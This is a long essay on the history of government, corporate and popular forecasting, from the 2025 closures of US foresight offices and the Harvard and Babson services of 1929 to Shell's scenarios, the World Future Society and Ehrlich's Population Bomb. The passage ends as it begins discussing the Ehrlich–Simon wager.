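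Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth closed the Office of Net Assessment on 13 March 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, his memo reassigned the civilian staff, sent the military staff back to their services and cancelled the research contracts. It also gave his deputy thirty days to plan how to rebuild the office in line with Hegseth's priorities. The Pentagon's spokesman also announced the closure and the rebuilding together, in a statement reprinted by Small Wars Journal (2025), citing efficiency, accountability and a focus on "the most pressing national security challenges".

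In February, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, had asked Hegseth for the net assessments the Office of Net Assessment had produced since 2007 and for ten years of its contracts, saying he feared it was wasting money and not doing its job. When the office closed, Fox News (2025) quoted him as saying "Praise the Lord." He put the saving at more than $20 million a year. That is about one dollar in every 40,000 that the Pentagon spends, so money alone is a weak explanation for the closure, but it was fair for a senator to ask whether the office was producing net assessments.

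RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, concluded that the motive for closing the office was at least partly political. Trump's supporters had long regarded the office as hostile to him. The day after the closure, a Pentagon account on X accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax", Trump's term for the allegations about his 2016 campaign and Russia.

Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked in the office, defended its record in *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025). In the 1990s, he wrote, most of Washington expected trade to turn China into a cooperative power, while Marshall's staff of about a dozen concluded that China meant to build the forces to overturn the American-led order. If the office did reach that view so early, the call was impressive and unpopular. But it is a single example chosen by a former employee, and because much of the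 office's work is classified, outsiders can't count the warnings that did not come true.

More than one administration had put pressure on the office. Defense Daily's *Forbes Concerned OSD Restricting Office Of Net Assessment's Role* reports that a congressman had earlier worried that the defense secretary's staff were limiting the office to stop it from questioning the military's direction. Ashton Carter, President Obama's last defense secretary, reportedly wanted more attention to near-term threats when he chose Marshall's successor in 2015.

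The promised rebuilding took longer than thirty days. In October 2025 The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it, and it came back with a smaller budget. In its August 2026 list of key officials, the Department of Defense (2026) still describes the office and its director's post as disestablished, and it names no director after James Baker, who left on the day of the closure. Both accounts can be true if the new head is too junior for a list of senior posts. In that case, the new head probably lacks the direct access to the secretary that protected Marshall's findings.

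### The Strategic Futures Group

The second closure of 2025 ended *Global Trends*, the American government's best-known public forecast. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the US intelligence agencies, had published it every four or five years since 1997. A small team, later called the Strategic Futures Group, wrote each edition for an incoming or returning president and looked about fifteen to twenty years ahead. HSToday's *AI, Augmented Reality Could Expand Terrorists’ Capability for Spectacular Attacks* counts the 2021 edition, *Global Trends 2040*, as the seventh. The Council thanked many outside institutions in that edition's acknowledgements, including RAND and the Institute for the Future.

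In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, abolished the group and cancelled the eighth edition, which its staff had already drafted. This was part of a much larger plan to cut her office from nearly 2,000 employees in February to about 1,300, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff*. Trump had talked to her about shutting the whole office.

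Gabbard's reasons for closing this group had little to do with cost. The *Fact Sheet* that her office, ODNI, issued on the reorganisation estimates savings of $7 million to $40 million a year from each of four other bodies but gives no figure for the Strategic Futures Group. It accuses members of a "deep state" of using the group to push a partisan agenda. Gabbard's team had reviewed the new draft and concluded that it broke professional standards of analysis to promote views that ran counter to "all of the current President's national security priorities".

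That sentence contains two charges. Breaking professional standards would be a serious fault, but the fact sheet gives no examples, and readers cannot judge the report because Gabbard cancelled it. Disagreeing with the president's priorities is not a fault in a forecast, since analysts who expect the sea to rise have no reason to expect otherwise because of a president's energy policy.

Former officials told The New York Times that the administration objected to the subject of climate change because it got in the way of support for fossil fuels. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* repeats their account and quotes a reply from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who denied that the reports had ever had a political agenda. Sullivan had served the other party's president and the former officials were anonymous,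 but the officials' account agrees with the government's own complaint about the president's priorities.

Nobody seems to have taken over the group's work. The National Intelligence Council still exists, and ODNI (2026) credits it with preparing the 2026 threat assessment, but that is an annual warning about present dangers and does not describe the 2040s. The Center for Climate and Security (2026), which campaigns on the subject, saw the assessment as further evidence that the administration was politicising climate intelligence. ODNI has also kept shrinking. *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June 2026 that an acting director had removed about fifty more people in less than a week.

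Some of the skill has survived outside government. The Stimson Center's *Top 10 Global Risks*, now in its ninth annual edition, draws on its writers' years of forecasting at the council. A think tank can publish such a list, but it has no access to secret intelligence, and no president is expecting its report.

### Was accuracy the reason?

The officials who closed these offices complained of bias, cost, irrelevance and poor standards, but none justified a closure by showing that the forecasts had failed. Gabbard's charge about standards came closest, though it concerned how analysts had reached their conclusions, and the years they were forecasting had not yet arrived.

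The fact sheet does not mention any comparison of past *Global Trends* forecasts with what happened. The first four editions looked ahead to 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2025, so her staff could have checked nearly everything in them by the summer of 2025. A poor result would have been a respectable reason to stop paying.

The defenders did talk about accuracy, but they chose their own examples. Paul Pillar, a former intelligence officer, pointed out in *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* that earlier editions had foreseen the possibility of global pandemics and rising migration. These warnings had some value, since they left the government less excuse for being surprised by a pandemic. But a long list of possibilities will include some that happen. To judge whether the writers had any special skill, a reader would need to know how likely they thought each possibility was and what else they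 had expected.

Neither side had accuracy scores to cite, so the argument depended on whether the people in power trusted these offices, and they did not. A good record would have helped the defenders, but I doubt it would have been enough to save the Strategic Futures Group, whose critics objected to the subject of its forecast.

### Countries that kept their foresight bodies

Several of the foreign foresight exercises that Rejeski and Olson list, such as Australia 2013 and the European Commission's Europe 2010, were single projects named after a target year. When they ended, no office remained for a government to close. Finland, the United Kingdom and Singapore are more useful comparisons because each kept a permanent body.

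Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993, during a severe recession, and made it permanent in 2000. Once in each parliamentary term, the government sends parliament a report on a long-term question, and the committee prepares the reply. Its seventeen members come from both government and opposition parties. The committee has outlasted coalitions of the left and of the right.

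The OTA also had cross-party control, with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats on its governing board, so that doesn't explain why the Finnish committee survived and the OTA didn't. The Finnish committee differs in that the politicians do the work themselves as part of parliament's routine, and the government must give them a report whether or not it likes the subject. Members of the US Congress could treat the OTA as a supplier and drop it.

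Britain's Foresight programme survived by changing how it worked. In 2002 it replaced the broad panels of the 1990s with separate projects on subjects such as flooding and obesity, run from the office of the government's chief scientific adviser. A department responsible for the subject normally sponsors each project, so at least one minister has asked for the findings. The programme continued through the changes of governing party in 1997 and 2010.

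British governments have not always been so patient. In 1983 Margaret Thatcher abolished the Central Policy Review Staff, a small unit that advised the cabinet on long-term policy. Somebody had leaked its work on drastic cuts to the welfare state the year before. This looks very like the American pattern, except that Thatcher agreed with much of the thinking behind the cuts and was hurt by the publicity. An office may therefore be in danger even when its conclusions suit the government, if they frighten voters.

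Singapore's defence ministry began experimenting with scenarios in the late 1980s. The prime minister's office took up the method in the 1990s, and in 2009 the government set up the Centre for Strategic Futures. Senior civil servants use the work directly, which probably helps it keep its funding. But the same party has governed Singapore since 1959, so the government's futurists have never had to justify their work to a new government that had campaigned against the old one.

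## What businesses buy from forecasters

While Congress was closing its foresight offices, American companies kept buying forecasts, knowing that many would be wrong. According to the introduction to *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), a *Harvard Business Review* article by a retired Royal Dutch Shell planner, forecasters seem to be wrong more often than right, but most American companies used forecasts anyway because nobody had found a better way to deal with an uncertain economy.

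Managers may pay for forecasts for several reasons. Even a fallible forecast can improve a decision if it is better than their own guess. A forecast also gives the departments of a large company the same assumptions to plan from. It can protect managers who have already made up their minds, because they can show afterwards that they took advice. Thinking about the future may also train people to notice change earlier. Scoring old forecasts can help test whether they improved decisions, but most of the evidence for the other benefits comes from people who worked in forecasting.

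### Panics and the first forecasting services

The United States went through economic crises in 1873, 1893, 1907 and 1920. In *Fortune Tellers*, the business historian Walter Friedman traces the forecasters of the 1920s back to these decades of turbulence, as Sambor (2017) explains in a thesis on the Harvard service. Samuel Benner, an Ohio farmer ruined by the panic of 1873, was an early forecaster. In *Benner's Prophecies*, he told readers which years were good for making money on pig iron, hogs and corn.

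Roger Babson founded his firm in 1904 to sell facts about the stocks and bonds on offer. According to the Richmond Fed, the panic of 1907 led him to see a market for analysis of what the latest statistics meant for the months ahead. His Babsonchart, which Friedman describes in *Business Barometers*, combined bank clearings, immigration, commodity prices, railway earnings and other figures to predict booms and slumps.

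The Harvard Economic Service, which started in 1919, looked more scientific. For $100 a year, subscribers received a weekly letter, a quarterly review and a chart of three curves that the statistician Warren Persons had devised. Curve A stood for speculation (mainly share prices), B for business (bank payments outside New York and commodity prices) and C for money (short-term interest rates). Fair, Shapiro and Dominguez (1986), in *Forecasting the Depression*, set out how the analysts made them:

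1. They removed the usual seasonal variation from each series of figures.
2. They compared it with a similar series that stood for the long-run trend. For short-term interest rates, they used the average yield on ten long-dated railway bonds.
3. They divided the percentage gap between the two by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the gap usually varied, so that a jumpy series did not swamp a calm one.
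4. They averaged the results to draw the curve.

A fall in curve A was supposed to signal that curve B would start to fall six to twelve months later. The rule fit the years 1904 to 1913 very well, but Harvard had searched the statistics of those same years for series that would make a good index, so the fit did not test whether the rule could predict. Curve C was also ambiguous. Interest rates were low after one slump and before the next boom, so an analyst could treat them as an effect of the past or a sign of the future. These problems did not hurt the Harvard service's reputation. *The Harvard Economic Service and the Problems of Forecasting* (Friedman 2009) reports that the service's director, C. J. Bullock, made agreements with economists abroad, including John Maynard Keynes.

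Irving Fisher of Yale criticised Harvard's indices and preferred to reason from economic theory. When prices were rising, for instance, he expected real interest rates to fall and production to grow. In 1923 he started a newspaper column of price indices to teach the public that the value of the dollar changes. By February 1929 he was advertising a digest for investors as "the trustworthy barometer of commerce".

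Customers may have expected less than the advertisements promised. The historian Jamie Pietruska studied cotton and weather forecasts from the late nineteenth century. According to Dayé, she concluded that forecasting comforted people by helping them accept uncertainty rather than by removing it. Her finding concerns the generation before Babson's subscribers, so it is only a hint about them, but it would help explain why they kept paying for charts they had seen fail.

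### What the crash of 1929 did to the forecasters

On 5 September 1929, Babson told a business conference, "Sooner or later a crash is coming, and it may be terrific." Share prices fell at once, in what journalists called the Babson Break, then recovered, and in October they collapsed. Friedman's profile in Financial History (2026) describes how this made Babson a celebrity. But he had been giving such warnings since the middle of the decade, and in the speech he gave no date for the crash. The Dow Jones average more than doubled between the end of 1925 and September 1929, so a client who sold at the first warning gave up a large gain.

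Babson then predicted the recovery far too early, saying that 1931 should offer the greatest opportunities for a generation. His business still grew. In 1930 he had about 15,000 subscribers paying $100 to $200 a year, or $1.5 million to $3 million in total.

Harvard's analysts were gloomier in the spring of 1929 than in the autumn. In April they expected some recession and thought share prices might fall for a long time. On 19 October, days before the crash, they wrote that nothing pointed to a serious recession, and that the Federal Reserve would ease credit if one threatened. In November they denied that a depression was coming. In December they forecast a recovery for the spring of 1930, and as late as June 1931 they believed that one was under way. By December 1931 they could find no grounds for predicting a revival. Harvard stopped publishing the curves after that year.

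The economist James Tobin told a story that makes the service look worse. In the summer of 1929, a statistical assistant noticed that the charts pointed to a sharp downturn. Professor W. L. Crum suppressed her finding because he saw no reason for a downturn in current business conditions and feared that a gloomy forecast from so influential a source might itself cause damage. Fair and colleagues found only mild support for the story in the data. Harvard's speculation index fell by more than 10 per cent between March and June, but two other share indices show no such fall, so it may have been an error in Harvard's figures.

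Fisher saw none of the warning signs. In early September he dismissed the alarm over share prices, and after the crash he wrote that the market had good reason to recover "on a new plateau". He was more optimistic than Harvard throughout 1930 and 1931, and he lost his own fortune in the market. He began selling a more detailed forecasting service only in early 1930, after the crash. He twice replaced it with a similar service, the last of which closed in 1934.

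Fair and colleagues applied modern statistical methods to the figures that Harvard and Fisher had collected, to test whether the Depression could have been foreseen. They concluded that both forecasters were consistently too optimistic, but that nothing in the data made their optimism unreasonable. This suggests that a careful reader of the best statistics of 1929 would have missed the Depression. It does not prove that Babson was merely lucky, because he used other figures. He also failed to predict how long the Depression would last, but he could advertise one spectacular warning.

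### Cowles's test of the stock-market forecasters

Alfred Cowles, an investor and economist, began keeping records of stock-market forecasters at the end of 1927. He presented his results on the last day of 1932 and published them in *Econometrica* the next year. In *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (Cowles, 1932), he examined 45 professional agencies in two overlapping tests, one of choosing shares and one of predicting the whole market.

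His first test covered 16 financial services and 20 fire insurance companies, which chose shares for their own funds. The services made some 7,500 recommendations, according to Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle*. An investor who followed them would have done 1.43 per cent a year worse than the average share. The insurers did 1.2 per cent a year worse than the average.

For the second test, Cowles calculated what a reader would have earned by following each of 24 publications that predicted the market's direction between January 1928 and June 1932. He then drew cards to produce random forecasts for comparison. As a group, the publications did about 4 per cent a year worse than the average random forecaster. A few did well, but in any group of 24 guessers, at least one will usually do well by luck. The best publications' records were hardly better than the best random ones.

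The twenty-fifth publication was *The Wall Street Journal*, whose editor William Peter Hamilton had been forecasting since 1904. Hamilton had announced a change in the market's outlook 90 times and been right 45 times.

The period was short, and one enormous crash dominated it. In a 1944 follow-up, Cowles extended the records of 11 forecasters, seven of them to fifteen and a half years, and again found no evidence of skill. But share prices are particularly hard to forecast because other investors are trying to act on the same information first. A manufacturer who buys a forecast of next year's demand for steel does not have that problem. Cowles's results are strong evidence against paying for stock tips but much weaker evidence against business forecasting in general.

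### Recessions and year-ahead outlooks

A recession is probably the most useful thing an economist could predict for a business, but economists have a poor record of predicting them. In *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts?* (2001), Prakash Loungani of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) compared private economists' average forecasts with outcomes around the world. Forecasters had predicted, a year in advance, two of 60 recessions in the 1990s. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018), which Loungani wrote with Zidong An and João Tovar Jalles, extended the comparison to 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Forecasters generally recognized that a recession year would be different, but they greatly underestimated the fall in output until the year was almost over. Official bodies did no better than private economists.

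Forecasters have also predicted recessions that did not happen. Most big banks forecast one for 2023, but the economy grew. Investors put a record amount into money-market funds, which hold cash and very short-term debt, and missed a 24 per cent rise in American shares.

Erika Mouynes, a former foreign minister of Panama who once worked on Wall Street, graded 135 year-ahead outlooks from the past decade in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts* (Mouynes, 2026), a *Fortune* column published on 30 October. The outlooks came from fifteen institutions, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi, the IMF and the advisory firm Teneo. She used a public set of scoring rules, and a second researcher scored every outlook independently.

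Only 16 per cent of the outlooks, or about 22, named the event that later moved markets. Three explained how the event would affect an investor's portfolio. Mouynes also says the banks' targets for the S&P 500 share index did worse than a coin flip, but her examples cover only two years, too few to establish this. The banks expected a rise in 2022, when shares fell by 19 per cent, and were too pessimistic in 2023.

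Mouynes runs a firm that sells geopolitical advice, so she was grading her competitors, though the second scorer gives some protection against bias. A bigger problem is that her column has no baseline for the 16 per cent. An outlook published in December 2019 could hardly have named the pandemic that sent markets down three months later, and nobody knows how many events a well-read amateur would have named over the same decade. The finding that only three outlooks explained the effect on a portfolio is more damaging, because the forecasters could control that. One theme she quotes, "Trump is a risk", gives an investor little to act on.

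At least two companies grade their own forecasts, so she is not quite right that nobody does. GZERO Media's *Top risks of 2025, reviewed* grades the ten political risks that its parent company, Eurasia Group, had listed a year earlier, and Stratfor's *Grading Our 2025 Annual Forecast* (2026) does the same for that firm's predictions. The first item on Eurasia Group's list was that a lack of international leadership would get a lot worse, which is vague enough to give the grader a lot of discretion.

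Mouynes compares the outlooks with managed investment funds. Over the fifteen years to 2025, nine in ten funds that picked large American companies did worse than the S&P 500, and customers moved their money to cheap index funds. Cowles had published similar evidence in 1933, but the trade in stock tips continued. Investors in the 1930s had no index funds to move to, and a company that gives up its economic forecast today still needs some number for next year's budget.

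Economies grow in most years, so a forecast of moderate growth will usually be roughly right. Wack thought this was dangerous because managers learn to trust forecasts in calm years and are still relying on them when a sudden change makes them useless.

### Shell's scenarios, from Kahn to the oil shock

Wack had seen this happen at Shell. In 1965 Shell introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a computer system that projected the company's cash flow six years ahead. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) recounts that the system got a lot wrong even within six years, while many of Shell's commitments lasted much longer. Also in 1965, a manager named Jimmy Davidson gave Ted Newland, a company veteran, a cubicle on the eighteenth floor of the London headquarters and told him to think about the future.

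The method came from Herman Kahn, who wrote war scenarios at RAND and then founded the Hudson Institute, which sold similar exercises to corporations. Shell was an early client. According to Turnbull's *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (2022), Wack, then a planner at Shell's French company, met Kahn in California in 1965. Two years later, Wack and Newland took part in a Hudson exercise that looked ahead to 2000.

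The exercise produced two main scenarios, which Andersson describes in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021). In one, which Shell called the Belle Epoque, growth continued, raw materials stayed plentiful, and multinational companies dominated trade. In the other, the "world of internal contradictions", producing countries restricted the supply of oil, Western governments responded with controls, and the big oil companies declined. Kahn's American school tended to attach probabilities to its scenarios, but Newland and Wack dropped them and required only that a scenario be plausible.

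Wack moved to London in 1971, and in June he presented three scenarios for oil to Shell's executives:

- Demand would keep growing without surprises, and the producing countries would take three times as much in tax by 1975.
- Taxes and oil nationalism would bring on a crisis and slow demand.
- Coal and nuclear power would eventually overtake oil.

Turnbull finds that the presentation had little effect on its audience, who could treat the familiar future as the likely one and the others as curiosities.

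In September 1972, Wack therefore challenged the familiar future. The planners expected world oil demand to double by 1985, and they examined whether each producer had a reason to pump the extra oil. Saudi Arabia and Iran already earned more from oil than they could spend at home, so they might prefer to leave some in the ground. If they did, supply would fall short of demand, and power would pass from consumers to producers. Wack expected this shift at about the time of a meeting that OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, had planned for 1975. After that, he thought, companies might deal with the shortage alone, governments might take control, or the two might manage it together.

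Shell issued six scenarios in January 1973. In one, called "Crisis", governments respond too late to a coming energy gap, prices spiral, and the producing countries nationalise the industry. In October, Wack and his fellow planners were visiting governments to warn them of something similar when the embargo began. Oil prices quadrupled. The planners were broadly right about how the crisis would happen, but they had expected it about two years later.

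### How far did the scenarios change Shell's decisions?

In a booklet on forty years of scenarios, Shell (2013) says that it gained billions of dollars from its 1973 scenarios because it sold refineries and other installations or decided not to replace them. Rejeski and Olson add that Shell was better prepared than its competitors when oil prices collapsed in the 1980s.

Angela Wilkinson, who spent nearly a decade on Shell's scenario team, and Roland Kupers, a former Shell executive, interviewed almost all the team's surviving members. Both had reason to want a success story, but they report "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies, and they call the story about the 1970s oil crises a mythology. In their view, scenarios about a particular project or country did improve decisions, while the famous global ones helped only indirectly. They also found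 that top managers largely ignored the global scenarios in the 1980s, which is hard to reconcile with Rejeski and Olson's claim about that decade. Shell came close to shutting the team down at least three times.

Michael Jefferson, another former member of the team, is similarly modest in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). He writes that nobody can foresee the future with certainty, and that scenarios highlight opportunities and obstacles.

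*How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces the origins of the popular account of Shell's success with scenarios. Two Shell analysts described the scenarios in a journal in 1979, and a managing director described them in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1980. Both articles present a sensible way of thinking about uncertain oil supplies, and neither mentions Wack. The story of Wack as a visionary who had learned to "see" from an Indian mystic dates from 1989, when the publisher Harriet Rubin commissioned an article from the journalist Art Kleiner. Napier Collyns, who had served on the scenario team and was then working on Shell's public relations in New York, had suggested the subject to her. Kleiner later ghostwrote books for two more of the planners, so several accounts that seem to confirm one another had the same writer.

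Turnbull accepts much of this but thinks Fosbrook goes too far, because Wack's papers show that the scenarios did influence the company. Wack recorded that Shell's leaders decided to warn the governments of oil-consuming countries so that they could prepare, and the visits of October 1973 followed from that decision. But other oil companies were giving similar warnings, and Shell had an interest in the response because it hoped that saving energy would make governments less likely to nationalise oil. Andersson, who worked in the scenario archive, similarly thinks Shell used the scenarios to try to convince its managers, Western governments and the public that multinational oil companies had a lasting role.

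The claimed savings of billions are harder to confirm. A company that avoided building refineries just before demand fell would certainly have saved money. But to credit the scenarios, a historian would want internal papers from before October 1973 linking a particular sale or cancellation to them, and a comparison with what Exxon and BP did at the time. Neither the insiders nor their critics provide these. The evidence supports the smaller claim that the executives had already discussed something like the oil crisis when it arrived.

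### A shared picture, cover and practice

The idea that businesses use forecasts to get their managers planning from the same assumptions has better support. In the 1970s Shell had two parent companies, two headquarters and some 300 subsidiaries, and a committee ran it by consensus. Wack wrote that unless managers shared a view of the world, their separate decisions would lead to "management anarchy". Wilkinson and Kupers write that the scenarios served as "corporate glue" in those years. Both once worked for Shell, and they offer no measurement, but their claim fits how the company worked.

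Babson and his rivals did something similar for a whole country. In the interview *We need economic forecasters even though we can’t trust them*, Friedman told Justin Fox that their charts and newsletters gave people a sense that businesses in Cleveland and New York rose and fell together. *The Future Factory* (Andersson 2019) argues more generally that forecasters offer guiding images that people can use to coordinate. A forecast can help people coordinate without being accurate. But when it is wrong, the people who relied on it all make the same mistake, as the savers who held cash in 2023 did.

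Businesses may also buy forecasts as cover for their decisions. Mouynes writes that an outlook gives a board "a structure for a decision" it has often already made. Wack used a harsher comparison, borrowed from the management theorist Russell Ackoff, when he told Shell's directors that corporate planning could be a rain dance. It has no effect on the weather, but some people enjoy it, and it can explain everything that happens afterwards. In Nathaniel Rich's novel *Odds Against Tomorrow*, companies hire futurists so they can tell a court they tried to foresee disaster.

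Wack and Mouynes both knew the trade from inside, and their account is believable. But neither gives a count, and Mouynes's scores measure what the outlooks said, not what boards did with them. Company records showing whether managers ordered a forecast before or after they decided would be better evidence, but managers who want cover for a decision have little reason to keep them. These managers also need a forecaster whom other people respect, and few directors in 1932 could have defended themselves by saying they had followed Harvard. Even clients who want cover therefore have some reason to care about results.

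The remaining benefit, practice in noticing change, has mixed support. Shell's planners had built a model of world energy markets for their 2007 scenarios and used it to work out the effects of a deep recession. When the bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, they presented scenarios of recession and recovery to Shell's executives within days. Yet the financial crisis did not fit the model, and neither did the boom in American shale gas or Germany's faster move to renewable energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident. The practice seems to have helped the planners respond quickly to a financial crisis they had not foreseen.

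Wilkinson and Kupers also cite a survey of 77 large companies by René Rohrbeck and Jan Oliver Schwarz, who found that formal foresight work improved a company's ability to perceive and interpret change. Such a survey records what managers believe about their own foresight work and doesn't show whether their companies perform better. Managers' belief in preparation also rises and falls with events. The consultancy Bain & Company, which regularly surveys companies about their management tools, reported an abrupt and lasting rise in the use of scenario planning after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A decade later, 65 per cent of the companies in its survey expected to use it.

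## How rapid change and alarm create a public audience

Companies could charge scenarios to a planning budget, but around 1970 large numbers of Americans spent their own time and money on books about the future. They could see technology changing around them, and they had several kinds of catastrophe to worry about. The World Future Society is the best measure of this audience because anyone could join it and its officers and visitors left figures covering fifty years.

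### Nuclear fear and the World Future Society

In the early 1960s Edward Cornish, the Society's founder, wrote about science for the National Geographic Society in a Washington office that overlooked the Soviet Embassy. In *The Search for Foresight*, Cornish (2007) recalls that he had to assume at least one Soviet missile was aimed at the city. He sent for literature from the Australian Embassy and agonised for months over moving his family to Australia, but his wife would not go. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended peacefully but left him with what he calls an obsession with whether there was any way to decide what may happen in the future. A friend began sending him papers by RAND researchers and by Bertrand de Jouvenel, whose *The Art of Conjecture* persuaded him that people could at least glimpse the possibilities.

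In February 1966 *Time* magazine ran an essay on "the futurists", which made the word respectable just as Cornish was preparing a newsletter. He could think of only 40 or 50 people to send it to. Scores of readers wrote back, and that October about two dozen people met for lunch in a Washington steakhouse to hear him and his colleagues announce the new Society.

Perhaps a third of the people who joined the Society worked in higher education, and many of the rest were government managers, city planners, engineers or business people who thought that knowing more about the future would help them in their jobs. Most had not been through anything like Cornish's crisis. Cornish attributes the wide interest of those years to prosperity and the Apollo space programme, and he admits that some early issues of *The Futurist* amounted to "future porn". Prosperity also helped the Society because educated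 workers were so scarce in Washington that they felt safe doing its chores in office hours and taking long lunches at its meetings.

The Society started to grow during a boom, several years after nuclear war had seemed closest. So although fear explains why Cornish founded the Society, it explains much less about why thousands of others joined.

### How large the audience became

The membership figures conflict. AAI Foresight gives about 3,000 members by 1967 and says that the workload then forced Cornish to leave his job. Cornish reports 1,500 members at the end of the Society's first year and 4,000 in 1970, and says he resigned in the spring of 1969. The Society therefore probably had 3,000 members in about 1969.

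The Society's peak membership is harder to establish. William Halal, a futurist who paid tribute to Cornish in 2019, remembered about 30,000 members but gave no year. Slaughter (2007), in *Asleep at the wheel*, tried to check the Society's long-standing claim of 25,000 and received only an old publicity sheet. He then looked up the registered circulation of *The Futurist*, which was 17,500 in 2006. Every member received the magazine, and libraries and newsstands took copies too, so membership by then was probably below 17,500.

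| Date | Members | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| December 1966 | 3 | Cornish |
| March 1967 | 340 | Cornish |
| End of first year | 1,500 | Cornish |
| "By 1967" | About 3,000 | AAI Foresight |
| 1970 | 4,000 | Cornish |
| Start of 1974 | 15,000 | Cornish |
| Undated peak | About 30,000 | Halal, quoted by AAI Foresight |
| 2007 | 25,000 (the Society's claim) | Slaughter |
| 2016 | Almost 3,000 | AAI Foresight |

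Attendance at the Society's conferences followed a similar curve, rising from 1,016 in 1971 to about 2,000 in 1975. In July 1980, the First Global Conference on the Future was held in Toronto. *Why have the futurists gone upbeat?* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1980) reported more than 5,000 attendees, and *First Global Conference on the Future* (Myers, 1981) reported "some 5,000". Halal remembered conferences of as many as 8,000, but he was recalling them four decades later, and the two reports are better evidence because they were written within a year of the event. The Toronto figure also slightly overstates the Society's own following, since a Canadian society helped to organise the conference.

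Two years later, attendance fell to about 4,000 at the Washington assembly, a drop Martino (1982), in *The WFS Assembly*, blamed partly on the American economy. The next assembly still drew "several thousand persons," according to the Society of Actuaries' *World Future Society's Symposium* (1984). The fiftieth-anniversary meeting, in 2016, drew about 530.

### What *Future Shock* offered its readers

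Much of the growth in the 1970s followed the success of Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock*. Toffler, a former editor at *Fortune*, published the book in 1970 after years of research with his wife, Heidi. He defined future shock as the stress and disorientation that people suffer when they undergo "too much change in too short a time".

Toffler made the speed of change easy to picture. He divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of about 62 years each. People spent the first 650 in caves, he wrote. They have been able to write for only the last 70 or so, and have had electric motors for the last two. Most of the goods in an ordinary home date from the 800th. He also described how jobs, houses, possessions and friendships were all becoming more temporary, and cited medical research that linked the number of upheavals in a person's year to the chance of falling ill. He gave readers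 who felt harassed by modern life a name for the feeling and an explanation of its cause. He also suggested remedies, such as teaching the future in schools and keeping some parts of one's life unchanged.

Very little of this depended on predicting what would happen in a given year. Toffler told his readers that no serious futurist deals in predictions, and asked them to imagine the word "probably" before every "will". This let him write with complete confidence while making few claims that anyone could later prove wrong. Andersson quotes Toffler's description of futurists as a growing school of critics, scientists and planners concerned with the alternatives facing humanity, as distinct from astrologers and palm-readers.

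*Future Shock* sold millions of copies, and Cornish noticed its effect at once, as people who had thought futurists were cranks started to treat them as advanced thinkers. Some expected Cornish to know what was coming, as if he were "some kind of wizard". When his wife told him to address her mothers' group at church, he repeated parts of the book.

Cornish also asked why Toffler had not started a political movement, as Rachel Carson had with *Silent Spring*, her 1962 book about pesticides. Toffler's readers would have had to campaign against change in general, rather than against particular chemicals as Carson's could, and most of them wanted the better houses and medical care that change brought. They wanted more explanation from futurists, so they bought books, enrolled in courses and went to lectures.

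### Why scholars resented popular futurism

University courses on the future multiplied in the same years, and their teachers wanted to be recognized as scholars. The public, however, learned about the subject from paperbacks and *The Futurist*. Rejeski and Olson report that critics increasingly complained of "pop futurism" and of predictions that suited the forecaster's own politics.

Slaughter, a scholar of futures studies, is the angriest of these critics. He calls *The Futurist* unreadable and borrows the French futurist Michel Godet's phrase "futures for fun and entertainment". Some of this is snobbery about glossy pictures, but his more substantial complaint is that popular futurists describe new technologies without asking who has the power to choose them or whose culture and interests they serve. The same objection applies to a good deal of *Future Shock*, in which change comes from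 outside and people's main task is to cope with it.

Slaughter had a grievance against the Society, which had declined to promote a collection of work on futures studies that he edited, but he also acknowledged what he owed it. He went to Toronto in 1980 as a doctoral student with a thesis topic unheard of in Britain, and met people who were already teaching about the future in schools. Teachers had made up about a third of the attendees at the Society's first conference, and some 200 teachers attended a 1974 workshop on how to run such courses. The scholars who disliked popular futurism were drawing many of their students and colleagues from its audience.

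### *The Population Bomb*

In 1963 *Playboy* asked twelve science-fiction writers, including Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, about the years 1984 to 2000. They predicted stations on the Moon in the 1970s and three months' paid holiday by 2000. In *Futurism, Futurology, Future Shock, Climate Change*, Potts (2018) considers their confidence typical of the decades before the early 1970s, when worry about the environment began to replace faith in technical progress.

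Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, did much to spread that worry. He opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes governments began. The book sold about two million copies, helped by Ehrlich's repeated appearances on Johnny Carson's television show.

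Ehrlich labelled the three scenarios later in the book as possibilities, but his opening statement was a forecast, with a date and a rough number of deaths, and it was wrong. Famines in the 1970s, notably in Bangladesh, killed several million people at most, and the world's death rate fell over the decade. Farmers in Asia had adopted new varieties of wheat and rice that yielded far more grain, and birth rates were falling in many countries.

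It is hard to argue that Ehrlich's warning averted the famine, because India had imported large amounts of the new wheat seed in 1966, two years before the book came out, and Ehrlich had said that no crash programme could prevent the deaths. In 2009 he and his wife, Anne, who had worked on the book with him, argued that its most serious flaw was being too optimistic about the future, since they had underestimated dangers such as climate change. That may be a reasonable view of the planet's prospects, but it does not make the forecast of famine in the 1970s any more accurate.

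### The Ehrlich–Simon wager

The economist Julian Simon thought Ehrlich was wrong about resources as well as food. Simon argued that when a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to find more of it, use less of it or invent a substitute. Over time, he expected human ingenuity to make materials cheaper. Ehrlich expected prices to rise as a growing population drew on a finite supply.

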